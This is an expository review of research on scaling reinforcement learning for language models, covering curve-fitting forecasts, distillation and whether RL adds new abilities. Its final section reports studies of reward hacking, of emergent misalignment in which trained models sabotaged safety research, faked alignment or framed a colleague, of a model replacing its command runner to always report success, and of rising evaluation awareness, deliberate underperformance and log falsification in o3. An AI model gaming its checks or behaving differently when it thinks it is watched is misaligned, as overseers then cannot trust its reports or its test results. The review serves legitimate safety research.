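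Frontier developers may face the same ambiguity. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta has reported that the training score of Muse Spark, its commercial model from April 2026, rose log-linearly with the number of RL steps. The score could still depart from this trend beyond the range that Meta tested.

Repeating the fit can reveal some of the uncertainty, but even stable estimates can be wrong if the true curve has a different shape. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the same kind of sigmoid 100 times to test its stability and gets a standard deviation of 1.1% in the ceiling. The paper advises caution about differences smaller than that, and it treats fitted ceilings as a supplement to long runs rather than a replacement.

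### Forecasts for other tasks

The validation problems in the ScaleRL study came from the same collection as the training problems. This is normal in scaling research and makes the curves smoother, but people who use a model mostly care about tasks it didn't train on. The longest run improved steadily on AIME 2024, which suggests that the gains carried over to other competition mathematics. But runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their validation pass rate was still rising, so an accurate forecast of the pass rate could still have been wrong about the benchmarks.

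Cheng and colleagues tested forecasts directly on outside benchmarks. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average of five benchmarks, but less so for individual coding and planning tests. Averaging hides some of the noise, so a smooth average curve doesn't mean a developer can predict any particular skill.

A run can stay predictable when a second subject is added to training. When Khatri and colleagues trained on mathematics and code together, performance on each subject followed its own sigmoid, and both forecasts stayed accurate as the run continued. The curve for code had an exponent of 1.09, compared with 2.05 for mathematics, so it approached its ceiling much more gradually. Both subjects consisted of self-contained problems, and the researchers leave agents that act over many turns to future work.

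For agents, compute alone may not be enough to predict the result. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on software, web and app tasks, among others. Two runs on an 8-billion-parameter model used the same number of tokens and FLOP but ended 14 percentage points apart. They differed in how the researchers divided the data among new environments, new tasks and more rollouts on the same tasks.

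To measure each effect, He and colleagues increased one of the three quantities 32-fold while holding the other two fixed. They used the negative logarithm of the success rate as the loss and fitted a power law to the part of the loss that more data could remove. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code.

| What increases | Exponent | Reduction in removable loss from doubling it |
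|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Rollouts per task and environment | 0.11 | 7% |

The order was the same in all 21 tested combinations of model, algorithm and type of task. In the mathematics experiments, a new environment meant a change in how the tools worked, such as whether a Python session kept its state between commands. For other agent tasks, entirely new settings, such as another website or code repository, helped most. Adding tasks had almost no effect when there were very few environments.

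He and colleagues used these fits to derive a rule for dividing larger compute budgets. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about 2.2 times as many environments, 1.9 times as many tasks, 1.3 times as many rollouts per task and a model 1.8 times as large. They report that dividing compute this way was up to 1.7 times as compute-efficient as mainly adding rollouts, including at a budget outside the fitted range. Their models had at most 14 billion parameters, and they claim only that the order of the exponents holds generally, not their exact values.

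These results show a limit of the ScaleRL formula, which assumes a fixed model and fixed training data. A frontier developer usually adds environments as its RL budget grows. A curve fitted to a short run could underestimate the long run if the new environments are more varied than the old ones, or overestimate it if the developer only repeats old tasks.

How well results extrapolate also depends on how performance is scored. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers RL more generally, finds that average reward does not extrapolate well, but a relative rating similar to chess Elo ratings does. It argues against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary environments.

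### From small models to large ones

Tan and colleagues studied model size by training seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on mathematics. They measured the failure rate L, the share of held-out problems that a model gets wrong, and fitted it to compute C for each model size N:

log L = −k(N) log C + E(N)

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

Here k is the learning efficiency, E sets the general level for each model, K_max is the limit that efficiency approaches as models grow, and N₀ is the number of parameters at which a model has half of that efficiency. The researchers fitted K_max and N₀ to models of up to 32 billion parameters and used them to predict how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. For base models, K_max was 0.152 and N₀ was 17.4 billion, which gives the following values.

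| Parameters | Efficiency k | Fall in failures from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.004 | 1% |
| 7 billion | 0.044 | 10% |
| 32 billion | 0.098 | 20% |
| 72 billion (predicted) | 0.122 | 25% |
| Unlimited | 0.152 | 30% |

Larger models learn faster, but each increase in size adds less. The prediction for the 72-billion-parameter model was close. A separate fit that included the early part of that model's run gives a k of 0.114, about 7% below the value predicted from smaller models. For instruction-tuned models, the two fits agree almost exactly at this size.

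At the start of training, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion-parameter one for the same total compute, because each of its steps used less compute and it could take more of them. A longer run can therefore reverse a comparison of model sizes, just as it can reverse a comparison of batch sizes.

The evidence that efficiency levels off is limited, since only one model in the series is larger than 32 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test the trend beyond 72 billion. They repeated the experiment on four Llama 3 models, and the same formula fitted well, but with different constants. At 70 billion parameters, k was between 0.066 and 0.077, compared with about 0.103 for the instruction-tuned Qwen model of similar size. A developer therefore can't apply the constants from one model family to another.

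The formula also conflicts with ScaleRL's because, unlike ScaleRL's, it has no ceiling below a perfect score. The 72-billion-parameter base model still failed on about 44% of held-out problems after roughly 10²⁰ FLOP. If its trend continued to 10²⁵ FLOP, the low end of a frontier RL run, the failure rate would fall to about 11%. These runs were too short to show whether the trend would flatten before then. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues give an alternative S-shaped formula with a minimum failure rate, which also fits their data well.

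Khatri and colleagues tested a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which is a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. Tan's models were all dense, meaning that every token uses all of the parameters. A curve fitted to Scout's first 16,000 GPU-hours correctly forecast the run's results up to 45,000. Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute that the smaller model used. Scout's higher ceiling can't be due to RL compute alone, and it may not be due to size alone, because the two models' pretraining also differed.

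Some results from the 8-billion-parameter model did not hold for Scout. The 32-bit fix, which had made little difference to the smaller model within the full recipe, clearly helped Scout. Another loss function, GSPO, sometimes made training diverge on both models. The researchers could recover the smaller model's training by restarting from an earlier saved version, but Scout's instability returned after repeated restarts. A team that had tested only the smaller model might have left out the 32-bit fix and considered GSPO's failures manageable.

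The successful forecasts also extend only modestly beyond the fitted data. Khatri and colleagues extended runs to two or three times the fitted compute, and Tan and colleagues predicted a model 2.25 times as large as any they had fitted. A frontier RL run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses about 100 times as much compute as the longest ScaleRL run, assuming 10% chip utilisation for both. Developers can narrow that gap with their own intermediate runs, an advantage over anyone working only from published results.

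### Distillation and RL in small models

Testing RL on a small model can also make it look much less powerful than it is on a large one. DeepSeek reports in its R1 paper that Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of RL. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained in a similar way from the much larger V3 base, scored more than 70%.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter base model on outputs from R1, a method called distillation. This version scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, about 26 points higher than the version trained with RL. DeepSeek concluded that a small model may need an enormous amount of RL compute and still do worse than a distilled one. It also argued that going beyond the current limits of AI would require stronger base models and larger RL runs, since distillation depends on having a better model to learn from.

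The comparison favors distillation, because the distilled model benefits from all the compute that went into R1. If a suitable teacher already exists, the student's developer doesn't have to supply that compute, so distillation is the obvious choice. A developer who must first build such a teacher has to count the compute used to train it as well.

More recently, Cheng and colleagues compared distilling 40,000 mathematics solutions from Qwen3-32B to running 200 steps of RL on 48,000 problems.

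| Student | AIME 2024 before training | After RL | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 14.3% | 33.1% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.9% | 28.4% | 31.4% |

Distillation outperformed RL for both models, by 30 points for Qwen but only 3 for Gemma. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen benefited more because its teacher came from the same family and solved problems in ways similar to its own. The RL runs were also short, and Qwen was still improving when the researchers extended its training. Distillation on mathematics also made both students much worse at coding.

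Academic RL often starts from a distilled model. DeepScaleR and ProRL, for example, began with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. Their GPU-hours cover only the RL that followed, so a developer starting from an ordinary base model of the same size shouldn't expect the same score for the same compute.

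## Whether RL adds abilities or strengthens existing ones

Epoch AI's case for RL over inference compute included the claim that RL lets a model do some tasks that it previously could not do with any amount of inference. Researchers disagree about whether this happens. Some think RL only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, while others think it can teach a model to solve new ones. As Shen and colleagues point out, the answer affects how to divide compute, since a developer would have reason to favour pretraining if RL only improves reliability, and RL if it can add new abilities. Nearly all the evidence comes from runs far below frontier scale, and the answer may change with the size of the run.

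### Pass@1 and pass@256

Both sides rely on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When k is large, the average over a benchmark measures coverage, the share of problems the model can solve within k attempts. Suppose RL changes a model's chances on a ten-problem benchmark as follows.

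| Problems | Success per attempt, before RL | After RL | Pass@256 before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five easier ones | 30% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Two hard ones | 2% | 0.1% | 99% | 23% |
| Three harder still | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all ten | 15% | 40% | 70% | 55% |

RL has raised the share of problems the model solves in one attempt (pass@1) from 15% to 40%, but lowered the share it solves at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) from 70% to 55%. The whole gain in pass@1 comes from problems the model could already solve before RL, and the model is now less useful to someone who can check 256 answers.

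The zeros in the third row are a simplification. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that a language model gives every possible text some probability. In principle, then, the model could produce any solution before RL, but a solution that appears once in a trillion attempts is out of reach in practice. Whether RL "adds" an ability therefore depends on how many attempts the pre-RL model gets.

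### The case that RL only strengthens

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compares models before and after RL on mathematics, coding and problems with images. The mathematics models were Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. The coding and image models already had some post-training, so "starting model" is more accurate than "base model" for the version before RL.

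The RL models were ahead on every benchmark with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the RL model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

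Yue and colleagues also followed one run as it progressed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| RL steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
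| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The researchers concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. They also calculated how likely the starting model was to produce the RL model's answers to two AIME problems, and found those answers typical of what the starting model tended to write. In contrast, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by fine-tuning on its outputs solved more problems than its starting model at every number of attempts tested, presumably because it learned from solutions it hadn't written itself.

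The training run is weaker evidence about long RL than it seems, because it kept reusing the same 2,000 problems. At 128 problems per step, the model had gone through them about 29 times by step 450. After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, as one would expect if the model were overfitting. At step 150, after about ten passes, coverage had fallen by less than one point. A run with fresh problems might have lost much less coverage.

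Lower variety in the model's answers explains only part of the loss in coverage. When Yue and colleagues sampled the RL model more randomly to match the starting model's variety, its coverage improved slightly but was still lower. The choice of algorithm made little difference. Six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, reached similar scores, and pass@1 after RL was still more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256, so by this measure RL could have strengthened existing abilities much further.

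### ProRL's longer training

Nvidia's ProRL reached the opposite conclusion after training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps. It reported that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve, mainly on tasks where the starting model did poorly.

Their method was also different. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same model was trained on about 136,000 tasks, including mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. The researchers used settings that kept the model's answers varied, and they penalised drift from a reference copy. Whenever progress stalled, they replaced the reference with a recent version of the model and restarted the optimiser. When they extended the first stage without such a reset, coding performance dropped sharply.

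Pass@1 rose by 14.7 points on mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles. The logic-puzzle gain overstates what the model learned, because the starting model often failed even easy puzzles by putting its answers in the wrong format. On several of the harder puzzle categories, the trained model often made no meaningful progress. Liu and colleagues suggest that it lacked the necessary skills or knowledge and might need more fine-tuning data first.

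Wu, Xuan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on ProRL, then tested two versions of the model with up to 16,384 attempts per question. For each question, they recorded whether the starting model and the RL model each solved it at least once.

| Of 3,404 questions | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solve | 2,400 | 2,388 |
| Only the RL model solves | 36 | 48 |
| Only the starting model solves | 163 | 175 |
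| Neither solves | 805 | 793 |

Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts may or may not solve it in a given sample. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, and there were several times as many losses. The second version had 12 more gains and 12 more losses than the first, so the net loss in Wu, Xuan and colleagues' results was 127 questions in both versions.

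The totals combine tasks with very different results. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, RL raised pass@1 from 12% to 96%, but the starting model and the RL model both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, RL raised pass@1 from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model reached 40% and the RL model only 30%. On three other puzzles, including BoxNet, the RL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. These three are the strongest evidence for ProRL's conclusion, but they are a small share of the tasks.

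The same study suggests that training need not reduce coverage. Wu, Xuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one mathematics dataset, using SFT in one case and RL with DAPO in the other. SFT maintained or increased coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, DAPO led SFT by 41% to 36% with one attempt per problem but trailed it by 55% to 67% with 256.

### Combining skills

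A model that can compute f(x) and g(x) separately may still be unable to compute f(g(x)). Learning to combine them would be a new ability built from old ones. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, Yuan, Chen and colleagues report that RL can teach a model to do this. The skill also carried over to a second task on which the model had never practised combinations, as long as it already knew that task's basic skills. They report that next-token training on the same data had neither effect. According to a summary posted with the paper, RL's advantage in pass@k shrank on easy problems but grew on hard ones, which is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found.

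Other studies show how much this depends on the training tasks. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to train models on separate mathematical skills, often to more than 69% accuracy on each. In almost all cases, the models then failed on problems that required two of the skills together. This is compatible with Yuan's result if models learn to combine skills only by practising it. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports the same asymmetry, in that training on combined tasks improved the separate skills more than training on the separate skills improved performance on combined tasks.

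*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan's result. It used SFT to teach models to solve single problems in finite-field arithmetic, then trained them with RL on chains of three to five such problems. RL helped a great deal if the SFT had included some two-part chains. Otherwise it had no effect, even though the models could solve each step on its own. A likely reason is that models that hadn't been trained on chains almost never completed one, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. If so, the studies may differ mainly in how often the starting model succeeded by chance.

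*Composition-RL* (2026) brings the idea closer to ordinary mathematics training by joining two existing problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. After RL on these pairs, models did better on chains of three problems than after RL on the original problems. Accuracy rose from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model. These figures are averages over eight attempts per problem, so they can't show whether the models learned to solve problems they couldn't solve before or only became more reliable on those they sometimes solved.

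Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, examined the structure of models' solutions as well as their scores. The task was to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. To make 31 from 2, 3, 5 and 7, for example, a model could write (3 × 7) + (2 × 5), which splits the work into two independent parts. With RL, the models learned balanced structures like this first and deeply nested ones later. Expressions nested on the right stayed difficult, perhaps because the model has to write the first number before it has worked out the rest. The models also solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on and used structures they had not seen in training. Park and colleagues argue that pass@k alone would not show these changes.

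### Sudden learning

If a model can't solve any problem of a certain kind, ordinary RL with a pass-or-fail reward should teach it nothing about that kind. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this limit with families of synthetic coding problems. The conference version, *DELTA*, explains that the starting model failed every attempt at some of these families.

On some problem families, the models showed grokking, a long period with little visible progress followed by a sudden improvement, but on others RL failed completely. Sun and colleagues conclude that RL can discover something new, "but only when trained wisely". When a model starts with no successes, the developer has to provide another training signal, such as partial credit or easier related problems.

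A model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 2.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Testing many problems from the same family lowers this limit considerably, but never to zero. *DELTA* is therefore strong evidence that RL can make very rare solutions common, which is a larger change than the word "sharpening" suggests.

### Which moves changed in the chess models

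Shen and colleagues used chess to observe this process directly. For each test position, they sampled 128 reasoning traces and calculated the probability of every legal move before and after RL.

The researchers first tested whether RL only sharpened the model's preferences, meaning that it raised every move's probability to some power greater than 1 and rescaled the results to total 100%. With a power of 2, for example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would become 78%, 20% and 2%. Sharpening makes the most likely move more likely but never changes how the moves rank. The chess models did become sharper on average during RL, but the power varied widely from position to position, and the formula fitted only moderately well.

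Shen and colleagues then tracked how RL changed the probability of the correct move. On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually already among the model's top three, and RL made it more likely. Two other changes were more common on hard puzzles. In one, RL brought a correct move with a probability below 5% into the top three, which sharpening alone would not do. In the other, the correct move stayed outside the top three and RL strengthened the wrong move that the model already preferred.

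Repeated sampling could still find these "nearly absent" moves. A model that plays a move 4% of the time will almost always play it at least once in 256 attempts, so Yue and colleagues would count it as an existing ability. But a puzzle often takes several moves. If a solution needs three moves, each with a probability of 4%, the model will find it about once in 16,000 attempts. Raising each probability to 50% would increase that to one in eight. RL can therefore make a solution practical to find by making each step more likely, even if the model could already produce every step. This may also be how RL teaches models to combine skills.

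RL can strengthen wrong moves, which helps explain why coverage can fall. The test positions weren't in the training data, so the model must have applied habits from other puzzles to positions where they didn't work. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes falling pass@k to a related problem, in which a model sees too few rollouts and commits to the wrong one of several competing ways to answer.

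RL led the chess models to explore more alternatives and propose better moves, but it hardly changed their maximum search depth. They still had difficulty finding continuations longer than five moves.

### Coverage and transfer in the October 2026 study

Cheng and colleagues found that the same kind of training can widen coverage on one task and narrow it on another. They gave their mathematics-trained Qwen and Gemma models up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The most common result, especially on mathematics benchmarks, was higher pass@1 and lower coverage, as Yue and colleagues had described.

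BoxNet was again an exception. Although Qwen had trained only on mathematics, its pass@1 on this puzzle rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's coverage of BoxNet also increased, even though its pass@1 fell. On AIME 2025, the two models' coverage moved in opposite directions. Adding coding problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction of change on CodeContests, a coding benchmark.

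Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies in 16 answers from each version of Qwen to each of 240 questions. A language model helped classify the strategies. After RL, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that did not appear in any of the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. On one coding problem, the starting model always compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 answers after RL used a faster binary search. This is weak evidence that RL added new strategies, because if the starting model uses a strategy in 5% of its answers, a sample of 16 has a 44% chance of missing it.

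Cheng and colleagues explain the coverage and transfer results with the simplified model they also use for their scaling curves. In it, a language model picks a strategy and then carries it out. RL favours every strategy that works on the training problems. This helps on a different task if the same strategies work there, and causes forgetting if they don't. SFT favours only the strategies in its examples, so its results depend more on how well the teacher's methods suit the student. In their experiments, SFT on Qwen's solutions made Gemma worse at every kind of task outside mathematics.

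In this model, coverage can also grow without any new strategies. Suppose a strategy works on a problem, but the starting model uses it only once in 4,096 attempts. The starting model then has a 22% chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts. If RL raises the rate to one in 200, that chance rises to 99%, although pass@1 rises by only about half a percentage point. A rise in pass@1,024 therefore doesn't prove that RL has created a strategy.

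### What small runs imply at frontier scale

The evidence covers a fairly wide range of compute. Yue and colleagues' own 450-step run used at most about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. They also tested ByteDance's DAPO model, which was trained with up to 60 times as much RL compute, and the starting model still overtook it on AIME 2024. ProRL used about as much compute as DAPO and also lost coverage overall. But a frontier run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be about 1,000 times larger than either of those, and RL might behave differently at that scale for two reasons.

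RL can improve a skill for a long time before the improvement is noticeable. Suppose that the success rate on some skill starts at one in a million and doubles every 50 steps, since each success makes the next more likely. After 300 steps, the length of a typical university run, the rate is still only 0.006%, and anyone who stopped there would conclude that RL had taught the model nothing. The rate reaches 1.6% after 700 steps and 52% after 950.

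The other reason is that large runs generate more rollouts. A run of 300 steps, with 128 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, generates about 600,000. A run of 1,000 steps with as many rollouts per step as Xiaomi uses would generate 25 million. A useful idea that appears once in five million rollouts would probably never occur in the small run, but would occur about five times in the large one. Results from small runs may therefore understate what RL can find.

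More training steps don't guarantee new abilities. The success rate grows only if the model occasionally succeeds and the gains persist when it trains on other tasks. Nvidia's training became unstable without resets. In another test by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, coverage on AIME 2025 and Minerva rose partway through training, then fell below its starting level. A frontier developer that trained longer on the same narrow set of tasks might only further narrow what its model can do.

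Some of the evidence against new abilities is also unreliable, because a model given enough attempts can guess the right answer. Every AIME answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 19 of 30 problems (64%) within 1,024 attempts and nearly all of them within 8,192. Wu, Xuan and colleagues found that ProRL's starting model led by 93% to 83% on AIME 2024 at 8,192 attempts, but this is weak evidence about reasoning when guessing could produce such high scores. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand. Among the hardest AIME problems that the models solved, they found valid reasoning for five of six with the starting model and four of six with the RL model. Their coding results, in which the starting model also overtook the RL model as attempts increased, are more convincing because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of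 tests by luck.

A frontier model may solve problems that its predecessor never could, but it is risky to infer that RL created this ability. Developers often add continued pretraining, better SFT data and many new kinds of tasks alongside RL. Any of these could have enabled the model to find the solutions before the final RL stage began.

For long tasks, the distinction also matters less in practice, because strengthening existing abilities can give the user a model that can do something new. An agent that performs each of 50 necessary steps correctly 80% of the time will finish the whole task about once in 70,000 attempts. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the agent will finish the task 61% of the time.

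### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could separate these explanations by training copies of one model, each in a different way. They would need a model whose training data is public, and newly written problems that it fails to solve in thousands of attempts. The problems should require answers that are hard to guess, such as programs that must pass many tests.

| Training | What it would mean if this alone widened coverage |
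|---|---|
| SFT on the starting model's own correct answers to easier problems | Strengthening existing solutions is enough |
| RL on a narrow set of tasks, continued for much longer | The length of RL matters |
| RL on a wide set of tasks, with the same compute | The variety of tasks matters |
| Continued pretraining on related text, without RL | The new knowledge came from the text |

The researchers should save versions of each model at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP and test them all with the same number of attempts per problem, k. If RL only strengthens existing abilities, its lead over the starting model should disappear at large k for every saved version. If new abilities appear only in longer runs, the lead on the hardest problems should remain at large k past some amount of training. It would also help to calculate how probable the new solutions were under the starting model, as Yue and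 colleagues did for two problems, because sampling can't distinguish a solution that appears once in a million attempts from one that appears once in a trillion.

At 10% utilisation, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about 28,000 H100-hours. Running each of the four kinds of training three times would cost at most about $670,000 at $2 an hour. That is less than the ScaleRL study cost, but more than most university groups can afford. A 10²² FLOP run would use a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run.

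A frontier developer could fill much of that gap by testing versions of a model it saved just before RL and at several points during it. This would show whether coverage grew or shrank at frontier scale, without the effects of earlier changes in pretraining or SFT. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, giving each version 1,024 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, with 10,000 tokens per attempt, would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.02% of a 10²⁵ FLOP RL run.

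## Whether safety findings from small RL runs hold at large scale

RL can reinforce unwanted behaviour, such as reward hacking, and that behaviour may spread to other situations. Researchers can study these effects cheaply in small runs, but developers need to know whether the same effects occur in production runs many thousands of times larger.

### Reward hacking in a small study and in Anthropic's environments

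In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on toy conversations in which an assistant exploits how its work is scored, with many of the tasks unrelated to computers. According to the summary in Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (2026), the models then hacked unfamiliar and more realistic tasks, and some also began to misbehave in other ways. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in unrelated situations.

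The models learned to hack by imitating examples in an SFT dataset, so they didn't have to find any hacks themselves. The study shows what can happen after a model learns to hack, but not whether RL would teach it to.

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which used RL on coding environments from the company's own training. Claude reportedly had great difficulty finding hacks unaided, so the researchers either described them in the prompt or first trained the model on synthetic documents, such as invented articles, that explained them. Models that learned to hack also pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety research. Yudelson and Ivanov describe the misalignment as strong and consistent across all of Anthropic's tests.

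Three remedies worked: preventing the hacks, giving the model varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt tells the model that hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still hacks, but the behaviour doesn't spread. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes inoculation prompting as the most reliable of the three.

In Anthropic's study, hacking again led to other misbehaviour, which supports the earlier finding. The study isn't a replication, though, because it used a different model, training method and tasks, so comparing the two studies can't show what scale contributed. "Production" describes the environments rather than the length of the run, and an experiment in production environments can use far less compute than the RL behind a released model.

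### Replications with open models

Outside groups have since used RL to train open models to hack. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), followed Anthropic's procedure as closely as public information allowed. Jose and Stastny built a simpler version with 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. Yudelson and Ivanov gave their models no information about hacks and let them find their own.

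| | Golechha and colleagues | Jose and Stastny | Yudelson and Ivanov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Olmo 3 (7B and 32B), GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) | Llama 3.3 70B | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B |
| Source of the hacks | Prompts, synthetic documents or both | Prompts, with or without synthetic documents | The model's own exploration |
| Broad misalignment | Inconsistent | Clear increase | Almost none |
| Inoculation prompting | Unclear effect | Prevented the increase | Tried only in reverse, with no effect |

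The AISI results depend heavily on one test, in which the model plays a trading assistant that can expand its own role by framing a human colleague for a compliance violation. After training on synthetic documents and then RL, one run of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed the colleague 65% of the time. That run averaged 12.8% across all six misalignment tests, but 2.4% excluding this test. A second run of the same model framed the colleague 39% of the time.

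Jose and Stastny got a clearer result from only 24 training steps of four problems each, and repeated the main conditions five times. Runs that learned to hack ended with misalignment scores of 0.25–0.36, while models trained with inoculation prompts scored about the same as models that never hacked. Broad misalignment therefore doesn't require a long run, at least when the prompt describes the hacks.

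Running the same experiment for longer would probably add little misalignment. GRPO has no learning signal once every rollout in a group hacks successfully, and misalignment stopped rising at that point. A production run with many environments could keep exposing the model to new loopholes, so the total effect might be larger.

Jose and Stastny also tested whether synthetic documents could replace the inoculation prompt. After training on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour, the model defended this view even in debates. Yet after RL it was more misaligned than the models that had not been trained on these documents, with scores of 0.37–0.55. What the model said about hacking before RL was therefore a poor predictor of how RL would affect it. The researchers caution that developers may use much more of this document training, which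 could work better.

In Yudelson and Ivanov's experiments, the models learned to hack new coding environments. GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran its commands with one that always reported success. But scores on Anthropic's six misalignment tests stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. The researchers then told the models during training that hacking was evil, hoping that disobedience would make them more broadly misaligned, but it did not.

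Both models did become broadly misaligned after SFT on insecure code, so they weren't immune to it. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that their varied environments taught the models separate tricks, whereas synthetic documents may teach a model to treat hacking as a single trait associated with malice. They also acknowledge that their RL may have been too short or poorly tuned.

Model size doesn't explain the differences. In the AISI runs with synthetic documents, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model was more misaligned than the 32-billion-parameter one, and the much larger Kimi K2.5 showed almost no broad misalignment in Yudelson and Ivanov's study. The starting model seems to matter. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which covers 26 kinds of exploit, fine-tuned Qwen models hacked more on unfamiliar exploits only when asked to hack, while GPT-OSS models did so with or without being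 asked.

Published results may also overstate how easily RL produces broad misalignment. One commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post claims that several earlier attempts failed and went unpublished.

### Evaluation awareness during RL

A model's written reasoning sometimes includes a statement that the current task may be a test, which is called verbalised evaluation awareness. Safety tests can be misleading if the model behaves better when it identifies a task as a possible test.

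In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that o3's reasoning about being evaluated had increased during training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, examines this increase during part of o3's capabilities-focused RL, before any safety training. The share of samples showing evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, although this training included no alignment tasks, and stayed at zero on tests of engineering ability.

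A broader habit, called metagaming, increased on both kinds of test. It covers any reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored that goes beyond the information in the scenario. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the rise, because metagaming also increased on a test where reasoning length stayed roughly constant.

In one test, evaluation awareness rose during training when the model learned that a high score would prevent its deployment. There was no such rise when the researchers changed the scenario so that a low score would prevent deployment. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a related trend, in which a model increasingly favoured hints about reward over direct instructions as capabilities-focused RL went on.

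Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no broad misalignment when they ran some of Anthropic's tests on o3. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because successful reward hacking remained very rare in this part of o3's training. They also report more metagaming during newer RL runs. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical essay, questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming.

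Between late capabilities-focused RL and the released model, o3's rates of metagaming and misaligned actions fell on one test and rose on another. On a test of log falsification, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. On a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. The researchers don't yet know whether the fall on the first test reflects better motives or only that the model reasons less openly about oversight.

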